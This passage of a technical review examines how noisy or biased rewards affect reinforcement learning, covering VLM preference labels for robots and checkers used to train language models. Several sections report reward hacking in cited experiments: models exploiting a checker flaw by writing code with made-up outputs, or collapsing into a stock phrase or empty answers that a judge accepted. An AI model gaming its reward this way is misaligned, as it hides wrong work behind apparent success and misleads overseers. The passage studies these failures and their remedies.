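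With a single answer per pair from Mixtral or Llama-3 8B, no method learned to solve the mazes with locked doors. Lin and colleagues then added random errors to correct labels for the maze with two locks, leaving 60% to 90% of them right. They also simulated asking about each pair up to ten times. At 60% accuracy, ten answers per pair raised the average return from zero to nearly the best possible, although each setting had only three runs. A majority of ten independent answers would be right about 73% of the time (counting ties as half right), and the network improves on that by combining answers across pairs.

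In this simulation, every repeated answer had its own random error. With real answers, asking Mixtral five times also led to faster learning than asking once, so at least some of its errors varied from one answer to the next. But if Mixtral makes the same error all five times, the score network treats the wrong answer as confident and gives the agent a large reward for it.

The robot task with a one-legged hopper shows how such an error can arise. The hopper should learn to move forward without falling, so the prompt asked the models to compare its speed in two states. Labels from the weaker models encouraged it to go faster instead, and on this task using the score differences did worse than using the scores directly. Lin and colleagues blame the prompt.

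### Randomised labels

Some experiments replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them, so the same percentage produces fewer wrong labels. A random answer to a question with two options is right half the time, so randomising 50% of such labels makes only 25% of them wrong. Randomising all of them is equivalent to flipping 50% and leaves no information, whereas flipping all of them preserves all the information, because reversing every label recovers the originals.

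In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained text reward models on human labels with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), with 0 for no clear difference. To add noise, they replaced a share of the labels with random draws from the seven levels. Three levels favour the better answer, three favour the worse one and one favours neither, so if the original labels are all correct and none is 0, randomising a quarter of them makes about 11% of the stated preferences wrong.

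They tested the reward models on two benchmarks that check whether a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Random guessing scores about 50% on both.

| Labels randomised | Wrong labels among stated preferences | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 23% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 36% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

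With half the labels randomised, the reward model lost about nine points on RewardBench and less than three on RM-Bench. Even with three quarters randomised, it stayed well above chance because nearly two thirds of the labels were still correct. It learned nothing only when all the labels were random.

Small differences in the table mean little. In the reasoning category of RewardBench, the score rose from 61.9% to 72.4% when the share of random labels went up from 50% to 75%, even though the data had become worse. The four-point drop at 25% may also be partly chance. Afsharrad and colleagues did not train a policy on these reward models, so the results do not show whether a policy would learn to exploit the remaining errors.

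In a second test, they moved labels up or down by one level, with equal probability. Scores on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, even when they moved every label. A one-level shift can turn "slightly better" into "no clear difference" or "better", but never into "slightly worse". No stated preference changes direction, so this test measures tolerance to errors in preference strength and has little bearing on flipped labels.

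## Experiments with one-sided and systematic errors

An agent can exploit a systematic error. If the judge overrates a certain kind of state, the agent gets extra reward there and learns to return, so an error that is rare at the start of training can become common. The agent can't exploit random flips this way, because nothing it does makes them more likely.

Suppose a language model is learning to do sums, and a checker rewards its right answers but also accepts every answer containing a certain word, though those answers are always wrong. At first, the word appears in 1% of answers, and 20% of the other answers are right, so only 1.2% of wrong answers get a reward. If each round of training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its average reward, which is 1 for answers with the word and 0.2 for the rest, the odds of the word rise fivefold per round. The word appears in 56% of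 answers after three rounds and in 97% after five, while the share of right answers falls from 20% to less than 1%. If the checker accepted 1.2% of wrong answers at random instead, the word would soon disappear. Real training also improves the ordinary answers, so the result depends on whether the model learns to use the word faster than it learns to do sums.

Most experiments on this problem use yes-or-no rewards or numerical scores for single states, rather than comparisons. They distinguish false positives, where the judge rewards something that doesn't deserve it, from false negatives, where it withholds a deserved reward. A wrong comparison label combines both errors, because the worse item gets the win that the better one deserved.

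### Rewards from image-text similarity

*The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied an early kind of VLM reward. The agents played Crafter (a two-dimensional survival game), Montezuma's Revenge (an Atari platform game) and a Minigrid task that requires touching objects in a given order. The reward came from CLIP, a 2021 model that turns images and text into vectors. It was higher when the vector for the agent's recent frames was closer to the vector for the current instruction. CLIP cannot answer questions as today's VLMs do, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

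The scores below combine the agent's success rates on the separate steps of each game. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, regardless of the instructions.

| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, latest frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
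| Similarity, several frames | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Several frames, with the proposed remedy | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| Several frames, remedy and novelty bonus | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

In all three games, agents with the plain similarity reward did worse than agents without it. Yet on test recordings from Crafter, 98% of the rewards were deserved. Those recordings came from expert play, while a learning agent gets into many states that an expert avoids. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent was rewarded for falling off cliffs. But false positives may not explain the whole gap in Crafter. Huang and colleagues found that their fixed list of instructions also held the agent back, because the list didn't cover events such as zombie attacks.

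To isolate the effect of the errors, they replaced CLIP with simulated judges that could read positions directly from Montezuma's Revenge. All the agents in this comparison also received a novelty bonus.

| Simulated judge | Area under the learning curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.550 | 100% |
| Perfect | 0.608 | 100% |
| Also gives small rewards near the target states | 0.183 | 73% |
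| Also rewards steps done in the wrong order | 0.051 | 17% |

With the last judge, the agent kept walking towards the exit door without first fetching the key. Huang and colleagues treat the run without a judge as one whose judge makes only false negatives, and conclude that false positives do more harm. That comparison favours false negatives, because a judge that never gives a reward cannot mislead the agent, and the agent could solve the task with the novelty bonus alone. In another test, they removed a percentage of the deserved rewards or added small undeserved ones over the same percentage of the map. False positives again did more harm, but there were probably far more of them than false negatives, because the map is much larger than the few target states.

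Their theoretical argument treats the reward as an estimate of how much the agent can still earn from a state, and applies an existing bound on the loss that a bad estimate can cause. The bound counts underestimates along the path the best policy would take, which doesn't depend on the agent, but it counts overestimates along the path the agent takes. An agent that follows one overestimate can run into more, and then the bound has no simple limit. The argument shows that overestimates remove a guarantee, but not that each one does more harm than an underestimate of the same size.

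The proposed remedy is a one-time reward of 1 when the similarity passes a strict threshold, which about 90% of correct examples pass. The method subtracts from this reward the share of time steps at which the instruction passes the threshold, so an instruction that passes constantly adds little reward. This helped a lot in Minigrid, but in Montezuma's Revenge it hardly helped unless the agent also had the novelty bonus. In Crafter it lowered the score, because the agent has to repeat actions such as drinking and the subtraction penalises repetition.

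### The condition for random errors

Later experiments mostly train language models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a checker, such as an answer key or a set of program tests, gives each answer a reward of 0 or 1. A common algorithm, GRPO, calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

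Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out when this succeeds despite random errors. Let TPR be the true-positive rate, the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Their difference is

J = TPR − FPR.

Right answers have an average reward of TPR and wrong ones an average of FPR. Subtracting the group average leaves this difference unchanged, and dividing by the standard deviation σ turns it into J/σ. If p is the share of wrong answers and η the learning rate, then p changes at the rate

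dp/dt = −η (J/σ) p²(1 − p)².

One factor p(1 − p) comes from the policy gradient, and the other from converting a change in the model's internal score into a change in probability. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the share of wrong answers falls if J is above zero, stays the same if J is zero and rises if J is below zero.

If the checker flips every verdict with the same probability e, TPR is 1 − e and FPR is e, so

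J = 1 − 2e = 2 × accuracy − 1.

The condition then reduces to accuracy above one half. Random flips also multiply the margins of comparisons by 1 − 2e. When the error rates are unequal, accuracy can be misleading. Suppose 90% of the answers are wrong. A checker that rejects everything is 90% accurate but has a J of zero, so it provides no learning signal. A checker that accepts all right answers and 70% of wrong ones is only 37% accurate but has a J of 0.3.

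Rad and colleagues tested the condition on Python programming problems with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that solved 12.8% of the test problems before training. They added random errors to the program tests' verdicts and averaged five runs per setting.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
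| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the formula predicts. Rad and colleagues also predict that errors with a positive J affect only the speed of learning, not the final accuracy. Their runs don't test this because they covered the training problems only twice. Even in their own theory, the prediction fails if training penalises distance from the original model, as it often does. A weaker reward signal then balances the penalty earlier, so accuracy settles at a lower level.

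At a J of 0.3, random false positives did more harm than random false negatives. This may be because, when few answers are right, a checker that makes only false negatives gives few rewards, so σ in the formula is small and each reward has a large effect. At 12.8% accuracy, J/σ is about 1.6 for this checker and 0.7 for the one that makes only false positives. With groups of eight answers, as in the experiment, the advantage shrinks from a factor of 2.3 to about 1.25, because most groups then contain no reward. Above 50% accuracy, the formula predicts that false negatives do more harm.

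### Delay, plateau and collapse

The J condition assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. In the example of the word that the checker always accepts, J stays positive throughout because the checker accepts every right answer and always rejects at least a few wrong ones. Accuracy still falls, because the errors favour one habit, which is using that word.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, deliberately built such errors into a checker. The models had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and a program can always compute the true answer to such problems. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each question. The models began at about 20% accuracy.

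Some checkers made random errors. Others rejected correct answers that contained a certain formatting mark, accepted any number close enough to the correct one, or accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. The table gives accuracy on new questions after training.

| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
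| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers with the formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any answer with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, accuracy rises more slowly but approaches the normal level. When the checker rejected half of OLMo3-7B's right answers, the model was still 13 points below the normal level after 500 steps, so with a fixed budget a delay can mean a worse model. In a plateau, accuracy improves and then stops well below the normal level, and in a collapse it falls.

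Systematic false negatives only delayed learning, because the model could avoid whatever triggered them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repeated English words that confused the language detector. If a checker rejected every answer on some subject, the model would have no way to avoid the rejections and could not learn that subject from the checker.

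The plateau occurs because the reward stops distinguishing between answers. With the 10% tolerance, the checker accepted nearly all wrong answers by about step 50. When all four answers to a question get a reward of 1, their advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

The words "Certainly" and "python" had different effects because each came with a different way of answering. A model that learned to begin with "Certainly" still went through the calculation, mostly correctly. Rewarding "python" taught the model to stop calculating and instead write program code and make up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

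Egashira and colleagues measured this with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, computed from the true rewards. A positive value means these answers tend to be better than the rest. They then trained OLMo3-7B separately with each of about 60 three-word phrases as the trigger, including these four.

| Phrase the checker accepts | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy at the end |
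|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating the instructions instead of answering. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before the model could exploit them. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread along with correct answers and cause a plateau.

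The initial error rate doesn't show whether errors push the model in one direction. Egashira and colleagues showed this most directly with a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a checker that accepted near misses on both sides, but it led to worse results, especially for OLMo. One-sided errors push the model to guess consistently too high or too low because the right answer isn't in the middle of the accepted range, as it is when near misses on both sides are accepted.

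An error also has to be reliable to be worth exploiting. When the checker accepted wrong "python" answers only 80% of the time, neither model collapsed completely, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was almost normal, probably because ordinary answers received more reward than wrong "python" answers.

The same three outcomes appeared in repeated runs and with a 32-billion-parameter model, but the effect of a particular trigger depends on the model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it never triggered the error, but its accuracy fell instead of levelling off with the checkers that accepted near misses.

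Using the correct checker at every tenth step was mostly enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct calculations. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available during a training run is in general not enough to detect the wrong answers that a checker accepts, so some outside check is necessary. The paper's remedy is to audit some answers for correctness and adjust the reward, which works if the adjustment outweighs the effect of the checker's errors.

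Training with real judges of text can also collapse. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in RLVR. In one study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that merely opened like reasoning, and after training, 94% of the answers consisted of the phrase "Thought Process:". In another, five out of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted.

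### Wrong answers in the key

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the answer key for a share of the training questions, replacing the true answer with the wrong answer that the model gave most often. On these questions, the checker rejected every right answer and accepted the most common wrong one.

With up to 30% of the answers replaced with wrong ones, most models did about as well as with a correct key. Qwen models kept their gains in maths and science even when 70% of the answers were wrong, but Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse once half the answers were wrong.

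J is negative on every corrupted question, so training on these questions pushes the model in the wrong direction. But wrong answers to different questions probably have little in common, while the same methods lead to right answers on many questions. The correct answers in the key can therefore outweigh the wrong ones, much as independent errors cancel across opponents in a ranking. This only works if the model learns methods instead of memorising answers. Llama's reward on the maths training questions rose almost equally fast at every noise level, which suggests that Llama memorised the wrong answers too.

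Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier training. When trained on eight questions with correct answers, Llama reached its maximum reward after 55 steps, while a Qwen model specialised in maths took 302. Llama improved less on new problems. After they trained Llama on 52 billion tokens of maths text and then on worked solutions, it learned even when 70% of the answers were wrong.

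### Why estimates of tolerable noise disagree

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the most optimistic results. They found correct answers in data that earlier work had described as 100% wrong. After they removed those correct answers, models trained on the remaining wrong ones did 8–10% worse on maths benchmarks than models trained on correct data. Real human errors in a database-query task reduced performance by 5–12%, and improved training algorithms did no better than basic GRPO.

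These results conflict less with those of Rahman and colleagues than the titles and summaries suggest. The loss of 8–10% occurs when every answer in the maths data is wrong, while Rahman and colleagues report little loss when at most 30% are wrong. A model can improve even when every answer it is trained on is wrong, possibly because of a side effect of how GRPO limits its updates. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, cites earlier work in which this side effect produced large gains on a maths benchmark even with random rewards. A good score after training on noisy labels is therefore weak evidence that the model learned from them.

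The effect of noise also depends on whether it reverses individual rewards or whole groups of them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without noise, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, reversing all the rewards in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than two points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

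Questions that the model always gets wrong may explain part of that difference. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, reversing the whole group leaves the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from that group. Reversing individual rewards with a probability of 10% creates at least one false reward in 57% of such groups. A single rewarded answer among eight has an advantage of 2.6, the highest possible, so one error can have a large effect.

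A noise percentage therefore means little without the kind of error, the model and the training method. Random errors at a rate of 40% can be tolerable, but an error that affects about 1% of answers can ruin the model if it is easy to exploit.

### From yes-or-no rewards to comparisons

A comparison label becomes a yes-or-no reward if every state is compared with the same opponent. If the opponent's quality is between that of a good state and a bad one, and the judge has accuracy p on both pairs, the good state wins with probability p and the bad one with probability 1 − p. These probabilities differ by 2p − 1, so the good state wins more often when p is above one half, the same condition as before.

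Like the word "python", the shut drawer that the judge mistakes for an open one wins almost every comparison but has nothing to do with success. It is only one image in a fixed set of ten, but a policy trained on the labels can produce more and more states like it.

The plateau may be less severe with comparisons. Once every answer receives a yes-or-no reward, that reward no longer provides a training signal, but a comparison can still rank two states that the judge would wrongly accept. If the misleading feature affects both states equally, the judge may still rank the better one higher.

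In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested patterned errors on actual comparisons. They trained simulated robots on labels for pairs of short movement clips and flipped 10% to 40% of the labels. Which labels they flipped depended on features of the clips, such as how similar they were or how much force the joints used. One pattern flipped the labels on exactly the pairs that the reward model was least able to distinguish, so near ties were labeled consistently wrong instead of at random.

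They gave these labels to RIME, a training method that filters out suspicious labels and copes well with uniform random flips. It did much worse with some of the patterned errors, and methods without a filter did better in most settings. But for a simulated walker, RIME coped better with errors linked to joint force than with uniform ones. When Li and colleagues used language models as judges, the models' errors resembled the patterned ones.

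## Error rates of real VLM labels, and what agents learned from them

A real VLM makes random, persistent and systematic errors at the same time. RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024) was the original method for training robots on VLM labels. Later work measured the errors more closely and tried several ways to limit their effects.

### The training loop of RL-VLM-F

The policy and the reward model both start with random weights. The robot acts in a simulator, and the program stores a picture of every state it reaches. At intervals, the program draws random pairs of pictures and sends them to the VLM. In the drawer task, it sent 40 pairs every 4,000 steps. The program discards the "no preference" answers, adds the rest to the earlier labels, refits the reward model on all of them and recomputes the rewards for all stored experience. The policy then trains on the new rewards.

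Recomputing the old rewards limits the harm from early mistakes. If a state's score is based on a few wrong labels, the score will change as similar states get more labels.

The prompt first asks the VLM for a written comparison and then for a number, and only the description of the goal changes from task to task. When Wang and colleagues asked for the number straight away, the robot did worse on three of the four tasks they tried.

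### Fewer errors on larger differences

Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by the difference in true task progress to see where the VLM went wrong. As the difference grew, the share of correct labels generally rose, while incorrect and "no preference" labels became rarer. The trend was clearest for balancing a pole on a cart, opening a drawer and pushing a ball into a goal. Correct labels outnumbered incorrect ones overall in every task.

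Some of the recorded errors may be disagreements about the goal. The true labels came from the simulator's reward function. In one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, this function gives extra points for grasping the cube, but the goal in the prompt was only for the cube to be close to the hole. A VLM that followed the prompt could therefore disagree with the true label because it ignored the grasp.

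The learned rewards rose overall during an expert's run but had many small dips. They were averaged over three reward models, so a single model's rewards were probably even less smooth. In every task except sweeping, the reward was highest when the task was closest to complete.

A policy can cross a dip in the learned reward if the reward beyond it is high enough. Suppose the reward is 0.6 with the drawer half open, 0.5 just beyond that, and 0.9 with the drawer fully open. With a discount factor of 0.99, stopping halfway for good gives a discounted return of 60. Spending 20 steps in the dip and then keeping the drawer fully open gives about 83. The robot still has to cross the dip by chance at least once to learn this.

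### Six of seven tasks

Wang and colleagues compared training on VLM labels with training on true labels from the simulator. The VLM labels worked as well or better on six of seven tasks. The exception was folding a cloth. They used GPT-4V for that task because Gemini-Pro, the VLM used for the others, performed poorly on it. GPT-4V's usage quota limited them to 500 questions, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 for the other tasks, so the worse result could come from too few labels as well as from wrong ones.

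In the sweeping task, agents trained on VLM labels did better than agents trained on the true labels, probably because of the points for grasping. This was also the only task in which the learned reward did not peak at the end of an expert's run, so such a peak is not a reliable test of whether a reward is good enough to learn from.

The pictures were easier to judge than ordinary camera images. In the three tasks with a robot arm, the simulator made the arm transparent to focus the VLM on the object. The camera also pointed at the object, and the arm started close to it. Making the arm transparent removes a likely source of systematic error, because the arm can't hide details such as the front of a shut drawer. On a real robot, software would have to edit the arm out of each picture.

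Asking the same VLMs to score single images between 0 and 1 worked worse than comparisons on all seven tasks. In the drawer task, the VLM probably gave most images a 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 everywhere.

### Error rates in later measurements

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) give a more exact count in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*. They tested a method called PLARE on four simulated tasks. For each task, they asked Gemini to compare 10,000 pairs of short clips, showing it the first, middle and last frame of each clip. The last two columns below assume that the accuracy figures exclude ties.

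| Task | No preference | Accuracy | Right labels per 100 questions | Wrong labels per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer-open | 3% | 70.0% | 68 | 29 |
| Sweep-into | 11% | 69.4% | 61 | 27 |
| Door-open | 10% | 70.0% | 63 | 27 |
| Plate-slide | 36% | 80.7% | 52 | 12 |

Plate-slide has the highest accuracy but the fewest right labels, because the VLM did not pick either option in more than a third of the pairs. For this reason, *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a test suite for industrial robot tasks, recommends reporting both the share of cases that a judge answers and the error rate among those answers.

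Skipping difficult pairs loses little information here. The number of labels needed grows with the inverse square of how far their accuracy exceeds 50%, so even with the skipped pairs counted, 100 questions about plate-slide provide about 1.6 times as much information as 100 about drawer-open. The number of ties is also a poor guide to accuracy. Müller and Kudenko, whose judges ranged from chance level to 75% accuracy, found that each VLM gave fewer "no preference" answers on the tasks where it was more accurate. In the PLARE data, however, the task with the most ties has the most accurate labels.

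Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared more judges in *VLM-AR3L*, using 100 image pairs for each of ten tasks, six of them standard control tasks and four from the video game Minecraft. The figures in the table are for eight older VLMs from 2024 and 2025, most of them small.

| Judge | Lowest accuracy on a task | Highest accuracy on a task | Average over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 70% | 91% | 82% |
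| GPT-4.1-nano | 60% | 81% | 68% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 52% | 90% | 67% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 53% | 79% | 63% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50% | 76% | 63% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 50% | 85% | 59% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32% | 69% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 50% | 54% | 51% |

These accuracies are not directly comparable with those for PLARE. The second image was better in half the pairs, and in the rest either the first was better or there was no visible difference. Chen and colleagues counted "unsure" as "the second is not better", so a model that is always unsure scores exactly 50%. Gemma scored exactly 50% on seven tasks. A model that guesses at random gets exactly 50 of 100 pairs right only 8% of the time, so Gemma was almost certainly giving nearly every pair the same answer.

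CLIP, the older similarity model, was right on only 7% of the drawer pairs, so reversing its answers would have made them highly accurate. But nobody would know to reverse them without true labels to compare them with.

### Whether better models still err mainly on near ties

Newer VLMs still do worst on small differences. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five VLMs and found 61% accuracy on near ties and 99% on distant frames, the same pattern that Wang and colleagues had found two years earlier. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a broader test, RoboPulse, built from robot recordings of 816 tasks. In each of its 1,800 questions, a model sees two moments from one recording and judges whether the robot has moved closer to completing the task or further from it. Several judges trained on robot recordings did better than general-purpose models, especially on the smallest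 changes. Ji and colleagues had filtered out ambiguous cases beforehand, so the small changes that remained had a right answer.

The wording of the prompt alone can change many answers, which causes errors that have little to do with near ties. On the Minecraft task of fighting a spider, Gemini-2.0-Flash was right on 82% of pairs when asked directly, but on only 62% of the same pairs when it first had to describe both images. On the soccer task, describing the images first raised its accuracy from 73% to 87%, again on the same pairs.

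Accuracy also depends on what the VLM sees. *Robometer* (2026) tested a version of RL-VLM-F's prompt on whole attempts at a task, but showed the VLM only the final image of each attempt. A reward model trained on robot recordings was 27.0% more accurate than the VLM on average when the two attempts differed in quality, and 32.4% more accurate when they came from different tasks.

Tests on expert recordings can also overstate a judge's accuracy. Progress in these recordings nearly always increases with time, so a model that merely recognises late frames will look accurate. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore compares its judges with a baseline that outputs how much of the run has passed, without using the pictures.

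### Dropping ties and using dropout

PLARE has no reward model. It trains the policy directly on the labels, using recordings made in advance. Each clip gets a score S, which is higher the more likely the policy is to take the actions in the clip:

S = α Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ).

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy takes action aₜ in state sₜ, γ is the discount factor and α sets the scale. A formula much like Bradley-Terry converts the two clips' scores into each clip's probability of winning, and training raises that probability for the preferred clip. A tie counts as half a win for each clip, which discourages the policy from favouring either set of actions.

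Luu and colleagues trained agents with and without the ties. Dropping the ties raised the success rate on all four tasks, by 5.2 points on plate-slide, where more than a third of the labels were ties, and by 1.4 to 3.5 points on the others. With only four runs per setting and a spread between runs of about 3 to 8 points, the sizes of these gains are not noteworthy, only that all four tasks improved.

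They also varied dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step. This makes it harder for the network to memorise individual labels, including wrong ones. The best rate was 40% on two tasks and 25% on the other two, and the differences were again small. Dropout can also help when labels are correct, and the test used only VLM labels, so the gain may be unrelated to label noise.

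Averaged over the tasks, PLARE succeeded 70.0% of the time, compared with 61.7% for RL-VLM-F trained on the same labels. This probably overstates PLARE's lead somewhat, because its figure uses the dropout rate that worked best on each task. Both methods also learned two simple tasks on a real robot, and PLARE did better in tests with ten trials per method on each task.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

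Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference VLM*, divide the labels into three groups and ask people about one of the groups. The labels come from LIV, a similarity model like CLIP, so they are noisier than labels from a VLM that can generate text about the pictures.

PrefVLM sorts labels by their cross-entropy loss, which measures how far each label is from the current reward model's prediction. It keeps labels with a low loss and reverses those with a very high one. It sends a random sample of the labels in between to people, whose answers also help retrain the judge.

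On five simulated tasks, PrefVLM did as well with 1,000 human labels as PEBBLE, which uses only human labels, did with 2,000. Having people label random pairs was less effective than having them label doubtful ones. After the judge adapted to one task, a similar task needed only 500 human labels.

When Ghosh and colleagues filtered the judge's labels without using any human answers, the results hardly improved. A reward model trained on consistently wrong labels learns to agree with them, so they look clean and the correct labels look suspicious. For example, if the judge usually mistakes a hidden, shut drawer for an open one, filtering could remove the few correct labels. People can correct such errors only if they see those pairs, and a pair that both the judge and the reward model confidently get wrong is unlikely to be put in the doubtful group.

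### Absolute ratings and a noise-tolerant loss

A VLM often picks one clip as better when the two are about equally good. One way to avoid this is to have it rate each clip separately. In ERL-VLM, the method from *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), Gemini rates one image or clip at a time on a scale such as "bad", "average" and "good". Two similar states can then get the same rating, and every answer is usable.

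Early in training, nearly everything the robot does is bad, so a reward model trained on ratings can fit most of the data by always predicting "bad". Comparisons avoid this problem. The raw scores in RL-VLM-F's drawer task similarly led to a reward of zero. ERL-VLM counters the problem by including every rating level in each training batch and giving rare ratings more weight.

To handle wrong ratings, it replaces cross-entropy with mean absolute error. If the model gives the recorded rating a probability P, the loss is 2(1 − P), which is at most 2, whereas cross-entropy has no upper limit.

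With two classes and a logistic curve, the gradient of mean absolute error with respect to the score difference has size 2P(1 − P), where P is the probability the model gives the label. For cross-entropy, it is 1 − P. At P = 1/400, that is 0.005 instead of nearly 1, so a single label that contradicts a confident model hardly changes it, even when the label is right and the model is wrong. Right and wrong labels for the same pair also have equally large effects under mean absolute error. With seven right labels and three wrong ones, the right labels always outweigh the wrong ones, and the score difference keeps growing instead of settling at 0.85 as it would under cross-entropy. Mean absolute error therefore acts like a majority vote, which protects the order but exaggerates the gaps.

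Luu and colleagues report that ERL-VLM outperformed earlier VLM-based methods on navigation and robot tasks. Label smoothing, which assumes a fixed error rate, did not help, probably because the VLM's true error rate is hard to estimate. Müller and Kudenko found that mean absolute error had no advantage over cross-entropy for comparisons, so its benefit may depend on the type of label.

### Ranking several images at once

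A VLM can also rank more than two images in one answer. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had GPT-5.6 Luna, with its reasoning switched off, rank three, four or five images from best to worst. They fitted the rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices. The best image is chosen from all of them, the next from those that remain, and so on. For three images with scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the chance of the correct ranking is

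e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5 + e⁰) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + e⁰) = 0.51 × 0.62, or about 32%.

The alternative is to split each ranking of five images into ten pairs and fit a Bradley-Terry model to them, but the pairs are not independent. If the VLM wrongly puts the worst image first, that one mistake makes four of the ten pairs wrong. A ranking also can't contain a cycle, so it hides inconsistencies that separate questions might reveal. The prompt required a complete ranking even when differences were subtle, so the VLM had to order images that were nearly tied.

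Each method used labels for four pairs or groups per round, for a total of 728 per run. The table gives average success rates over five runs. Where there are two figures, the first is for Plackett-Luce and the second for splitting the rankings into pairs.

| Images compared at once | Drawer Open | Door Close | Button Press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, one-stage prompt | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| Two, RL-VLM-F prompt | 92% | 39% | 28% |
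| Three | 74% / 83% | 40% / 44% | 22% / 36% |
| Four | 86% / 84% | 48% / 52% | 41% / 45% |
| Five | 81% / 89% | 54% / 47% | 26% / 7% |
| Oracle baseline | 86% | 100% | 88% |

No ranking size was consistently best. Splitting the rankings into pairs made no statistically significant difference after correction for multiple tests. Individual runs varied so much that five are too few to show which option is best. For example, RL-VLM-F's five runs on Door Close ended at 45%, 40%, 0%, 15% and 95%.

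The choice of images may matter more than how many the VLM ranks. In a smaller test on Drawer Open, with one ranking of three images per round, agents succeeded 27% of the time when the images were selected at random and 93% when they came from different stages of the task. The test had only three runs per setting, but the result is plausible because images from different stages are rarely near ties. They also cover more of the task, and Katkuri and colleagues did not report label accuracy, so it's unclear whether having fewer near ties or covering more of the task made the difference.

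### Combining absolute and relative judgments

Some tasks have no single order of states. Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position would need a higher score than the one before it, so after a full lap the starting position would need a higher score than itself. In their test, an agent rewarded for single states failed this task, while one rewarded for progress learned it.

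VLM-AR3L trains two networks on the same VLM labels. One gives each image a score, as in RL-VLM-F. The other compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and returns 1 for progress, −1 for a setback and 0 if the comparison is uncertain. The agent's reward is the average of the two outputs.

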